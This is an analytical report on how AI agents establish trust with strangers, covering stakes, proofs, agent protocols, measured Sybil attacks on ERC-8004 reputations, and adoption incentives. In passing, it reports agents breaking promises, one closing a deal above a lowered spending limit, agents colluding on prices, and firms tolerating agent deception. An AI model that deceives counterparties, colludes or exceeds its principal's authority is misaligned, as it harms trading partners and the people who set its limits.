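It is hard to decide which errors should make an agent lose its stake. Hu and Rong note that if agents lose it only for deliberate lies, careless errors go unpunished, but if they also lose it for accidents, honest agents may stay away. This problem is especially common with language models, which can produce confident false statements without any intent to deceive. Requiring large stakes also favors rich firms.

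Hu and Rong conclude that no single source of trust is enough. They would let agents do low-risk tasks, such as answering public queries, based on self-descriptions and credentials, but would require proof and stakes for costly or dangerous actions. Reputation could help a buyer choose whom to approach but should never replace a safety check. They reached these conclusions by argument rather than experiment, although later data on one protocol support their doubts about reputation.

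Proof works best for facts and stakes for promises. Neither reveals an agent's goals, but stakes and constraints make knowing them less important. Stakes work only if the agent, or the firm that controls it, wants to keep the money, and even then some agents break their word, as in Ng and Shen's market. Constraints don't depend on what the agent wants, so they are the safest choice when its goals are unknown, but they also restrict what an honest agent can do.

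### What can a receiver check today?

Firms and standards groups have published several protocols for agents that deal with strangers. Suppose the supplier's agent uses each of them to contact the manufacturer.

With A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents, the supplier publishes an "AgentCard" that lists its agent's identity, skills and contact details. The manufacturer's agent connects to the supplier's agent over a secure channel, so it can check which server it has reached. But the list of skills is the supplier's unverified claim.

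Google developed AP2, a payment protocol, with PayPal and others. Its main element is a *mandate*, a signed record of what a user has authorized, such as a spending limit and the contents of a shopping cart. AAIF's *how does agentic commerce work* explains that an agent can use AP2 together with Mastercard's Verifiable Intent to prove what its user approved. Hu and Rong write that a mandate doesn't show that the agent reasoned correctly before buying something.

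ERC-8004 is a standard for Ethereum and compatible blockchains. It has one registry for agents' identities, one for reviews of their work and one for independent checks of that work. A checker could repeat the work or verify a cryptographic proof.

Agent Name Service (ANS) connects agents to internet domain names. According to ANS's *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, others can check that an agent's identity belongs to a domain, its registration is current and it holds the right key. The project states that applications must still decide what the agent may do.

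Proof's *x401* is a draft specification that lets a website demand evidence before it gives an agent access. The site can ask for proof that a real person is behind the request, or for proof of residence, accreditation or a company's standing. Proof says in *Introducing x401* that the credentials also show that the agent is acting within the limits its user set. The specification doesn't require the site to tie this evidence to a particular agent, although a site may choose to.

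| Protocol | Who is speaking? | What may the agent do? | Are its other claims true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2A | Checks servers and logins | Leaves this to each user of the protocol | No check |
| AP2 | Checks who signed the mandate | Checks the mandate's limits | No check |
| ERC-8004 | Checks who controls a registered identity | No general check | Offers reviews and a design for independent checks |
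| ANS | Checks the domain, registration and key | Leaves this to the application | No check |
| x401 | Checks credentials about a person or firm | Can check a credential for this | Only what a credential covers |

The protocols mainly check identity and authority. A fraudster with a registered company, a domain name and a valid key could pass most of these checks and still claim that faulty parts meet the specification. With x401, the manufacturer could demand an accreditation from a testing body, but it would then have to trust that body. ERC-8004's registry for independent checks comes closest to testing an agent's claims, but as of May 13, 2026, nobody had put it into operation on the three main chains that use the standard.

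Authority can also change during a negotiation. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorizes its agent to spend $20,000, realizes it meant $10,000, and corrects the limit. The agent checked its limit only once, at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. A signed authorization prevents this only if someone checks its validity just before the deal closes.

Two honest, authorized agents can validly sign the same record and mean different things by it. In another of the report's examples, a buyer orders "18" of a coffee product for "03-07-2026". The buyer means 18 bags on March 7, but the supplier understands 18 crates on July 3.

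Checks on identity and authority are still useful, because penalizing a lie requires knowing who is responsible for it. Andrew Shikiar, head of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group for authentication standards, sets out three requirements in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026). Each agent needs a verifiable identity, each transaction needs limits set by a human, and every action must be traceable to a person who can withdraw the agent's authority. These requirements would help a victim find whoever is responsible for a lie, but someone would still have to detect it.

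### A reputation for less than six cents

ERC-8004 provides a rare test of how an open reputation system works in practice. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every ERC-8004 registration and review on three blockchains from the standard's launch in early 2026 until May 13. They also looked for signs of *Sybil attacks*, in which one party posts reviews under many names.

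| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a working service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Median cost of faking or destroying a reputation | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid reviews after removing the flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

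The percentages in the second row imply that only about 12,000 of the 173,000 registered agents were ready to do business. On Ethereum, 446 transactions created almost half of all registered agents. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* cites a second study, by Mafrur and Khusumanegara, that also found many registrations but little activity.

A reputation deters cheating only if it is expensive to replace. A supplier that can gain 100 from a lie will readily give up a reputation that costs six cents to replace. The low cost also hurts honest suppliers, because a rival can ruin their reputations just as cheaply.

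ERC-8004 bars an agent's owner from reviewing it, but the owner can use another wallet. Reviewers can attach proof that they paid for the service, though the standard doesn't require it. Requiring proof would have limited benefit, because the owner could pay itself from a second wallet and lose only the fees. A better system would have to show that the reviewers are separate people or firms.

Even then, the reviews might be too positive. Reid and colleagues warn that language models give praise more weight than criticism when they combine reports about an agent, so a reputation system has to reward people for reporting bad experiences. They found no system in use that both resists Sybil attacks and corrects for this bias.

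### Adoption in late 2026

Agents now have fairly standard ways to talk to each other, but not to establish whom they represent. Edwards (2026), in *Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack*, compared protocols by downloads, code changes and popularity on GitHub as of November 19. A2A has largely become the standard for communication, and Anthropic's Model Context Protocol for access to tools. Many approaches to verifiable identity and delegation are competing, with no clear winner. Edwards heads two companies with an interest in this market, but the status of the specifications supports the same conclusion.

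A2A is the most established of the five protocols. Google announced it in April 2025 with over 50 partners and handed it to the nonprofit Linux Foundation that June, according to veda.ng. The ANS and x401 specifications are still drafts. x401 was first released on June 25, 2026, according to Forkast, and the draft described here is version 0.2.0. Agent Community's *The Emerging Agent Discovery Stack* lists more identity proposals, many of them drafts by individuals.

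Edwards found that the most heavily promoted specifications are often not the most widely used. Cloudflare's Web Bot Auth has the most downloads among identity efforts. It shows which agent is making a request, but not whom the agent acts for or what that person authorized.

Identity standards also need issuers. Reid and colleagues say the technical formats for agent credentials are mature, but no widely trusted body issues the credentials. Websites had a similar problem until Let's Encrypt began issuing free certificates automatically. Agent credentials are also hard to cancel everywhere. The usual remedy is to make them expire quickly, which is inconvenient for agents that run for months.

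Payment networks are further along because they already know their customers and have rules for disputes. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which started in Australia in January 2026, lets the shop and both banks see that an agent, rather than the cardholder, made a purchase. But Reid and colleagues found in mid-2026 that organizations seldom deliberately set up their agents to work with one another. Firms relied mainly on constraint, giving most agents that dealt with outsiders narrow tasks and strict limits.

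### Developers and principals choose

An agent's developer decides whether it can produce checkable records, and the firm that uses the agent decides whether to put up a deposit and what the agent may disclose. Explaining why agents verify their claims therefore also requires explaining why these companies would let them.

Hila argues that AI companies may profit more from looking trustworthy than from making their products' output easy to verify. Unraveling depends on customers being suspicious when a firm offers no proof. But a language model can produce a fluent, confident answer whether or not the answer is right, so users may mistake fluency and confidence for evidence. If companies earn more when people use their products more, they have reason to improve how answers sound before making them easier to verify.

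Hila's argument concerns people who use chatbots, not agents that deal with other agents, and Hila doesn't derive it from a model of firms' profits. A simple calculation shows what it depends on. Suppose 1,000 customers would each pay 10 for an agent they trust. For 500, the developer can make an agent sound trustworthy, which convinces every customer that doesn't check. For 2,000, it can make the agent's claims checkable, which convinces everyone. If a share *c* of customers checks, the developer earns

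10,000(1 − c) − 500

from the agent that only sounds trustworthy, and 8,000 from the checkable one. It earns more from the checkable one only if over 15% of customers check.

That share could be higher when the customers are agents, because software can check a signature or proof in a fraction of a second. But Bottazzi and Park's experiment showed that software that can check evidence doesn't necessarily base its decisions on it. If buyers' agents respond mainly to claims, sellers have the same incentive to invest in appearances.

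Competition between users can also discourage checking. Hila describes a "delegation lock-in", in which careful users stop checking because rivals that accept AI output without question work faster. Each user saves time, but mistakes spread and everyone is worse off. Hila proposes remedies including audits, penalties and rules on disclosing where information came from.

A firm also has little reason to prevent lies that benefit it. Reid and colleagues argue similarly that firms profit at their customers' expense when their agents collude on prices. They conclude that a shared agreement has to require monitoring, because not all firms will adopt monitoring voluntarily. The same should hold for deception, at least where victims rarely detect it.

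### How many others must adopt it?

Some mechanisms are useful even if only one firm adopts them, such as a test log that a supplier publishes for any buyer to read. Others, such as a shared record of deposits or a secure place to exchange secrets, require both sides to take part.

Suppose such a mechanism costs a firm 2 per deal and gains it 10, but only if the other firm uses it too. If a share *x* of possible partners has adopted it, a firm that adopts it gains

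10x − 2

on average. This is positive only if *x* is above 20%. At 15%, an adopter loses 0.50 per deal and has reason to give up. At 25%, it gains 0.50, so more firms should join. If everyone adopts the mechanism, each firm gains 8. There are therefore two stable outcomes, one where everybody uses it and one where nobody does, even though all firms prefer the first.

Firms may also differ in how many others they wait for. Hila discusses work by Thomas Schelling and Mark Granovetter on the chain reactions this can produce. In a group of ten firms, one might adopt the mechanism regardless, one after one other firm has, one after two others, and so on up to nine. All ten would then adopt it. But if the firm waiting for one other waited for two instead, only the first firm would adopt it. Two industries with almost identical firms could therefore end up with very different practices.

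A better mechanism can also lose to one that is already popular. The economist Brian Arthur, whom Hila cites, called this lock-in. Suppose 60% of firms use a protocol that checks only identity and is worth 5 to a firm when both sides have it. A second protocol costs the same but also checks facts, which makes it worth 10, and only 20% of firms use it. A firm that will support only one of them expects a value of 3 from the first and 2 from the second. It will choose the second only once more than 30% of firms use it.

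Firms can avoid this choice if the protocols work together. For example, x401 leaves payment to other protocols, so a site can use it without replacing its payment system. Checks on facts could likewise be added to the identity protocols that firms already use.

A subsidy can lower the threshold. If it cuts the mechanism's cost from 2 to 0.50, adoption is worthwhile once more than 5% of partners use the mechanism. A large customer can also make adoption worthwhile by insisting on it. If one manufacturer accounts for 30% of a supplier's deals and uses the mechanism, the supplier gains an average of 1 per deal by adopting it without a subsidy, even if none of its other customers use it.
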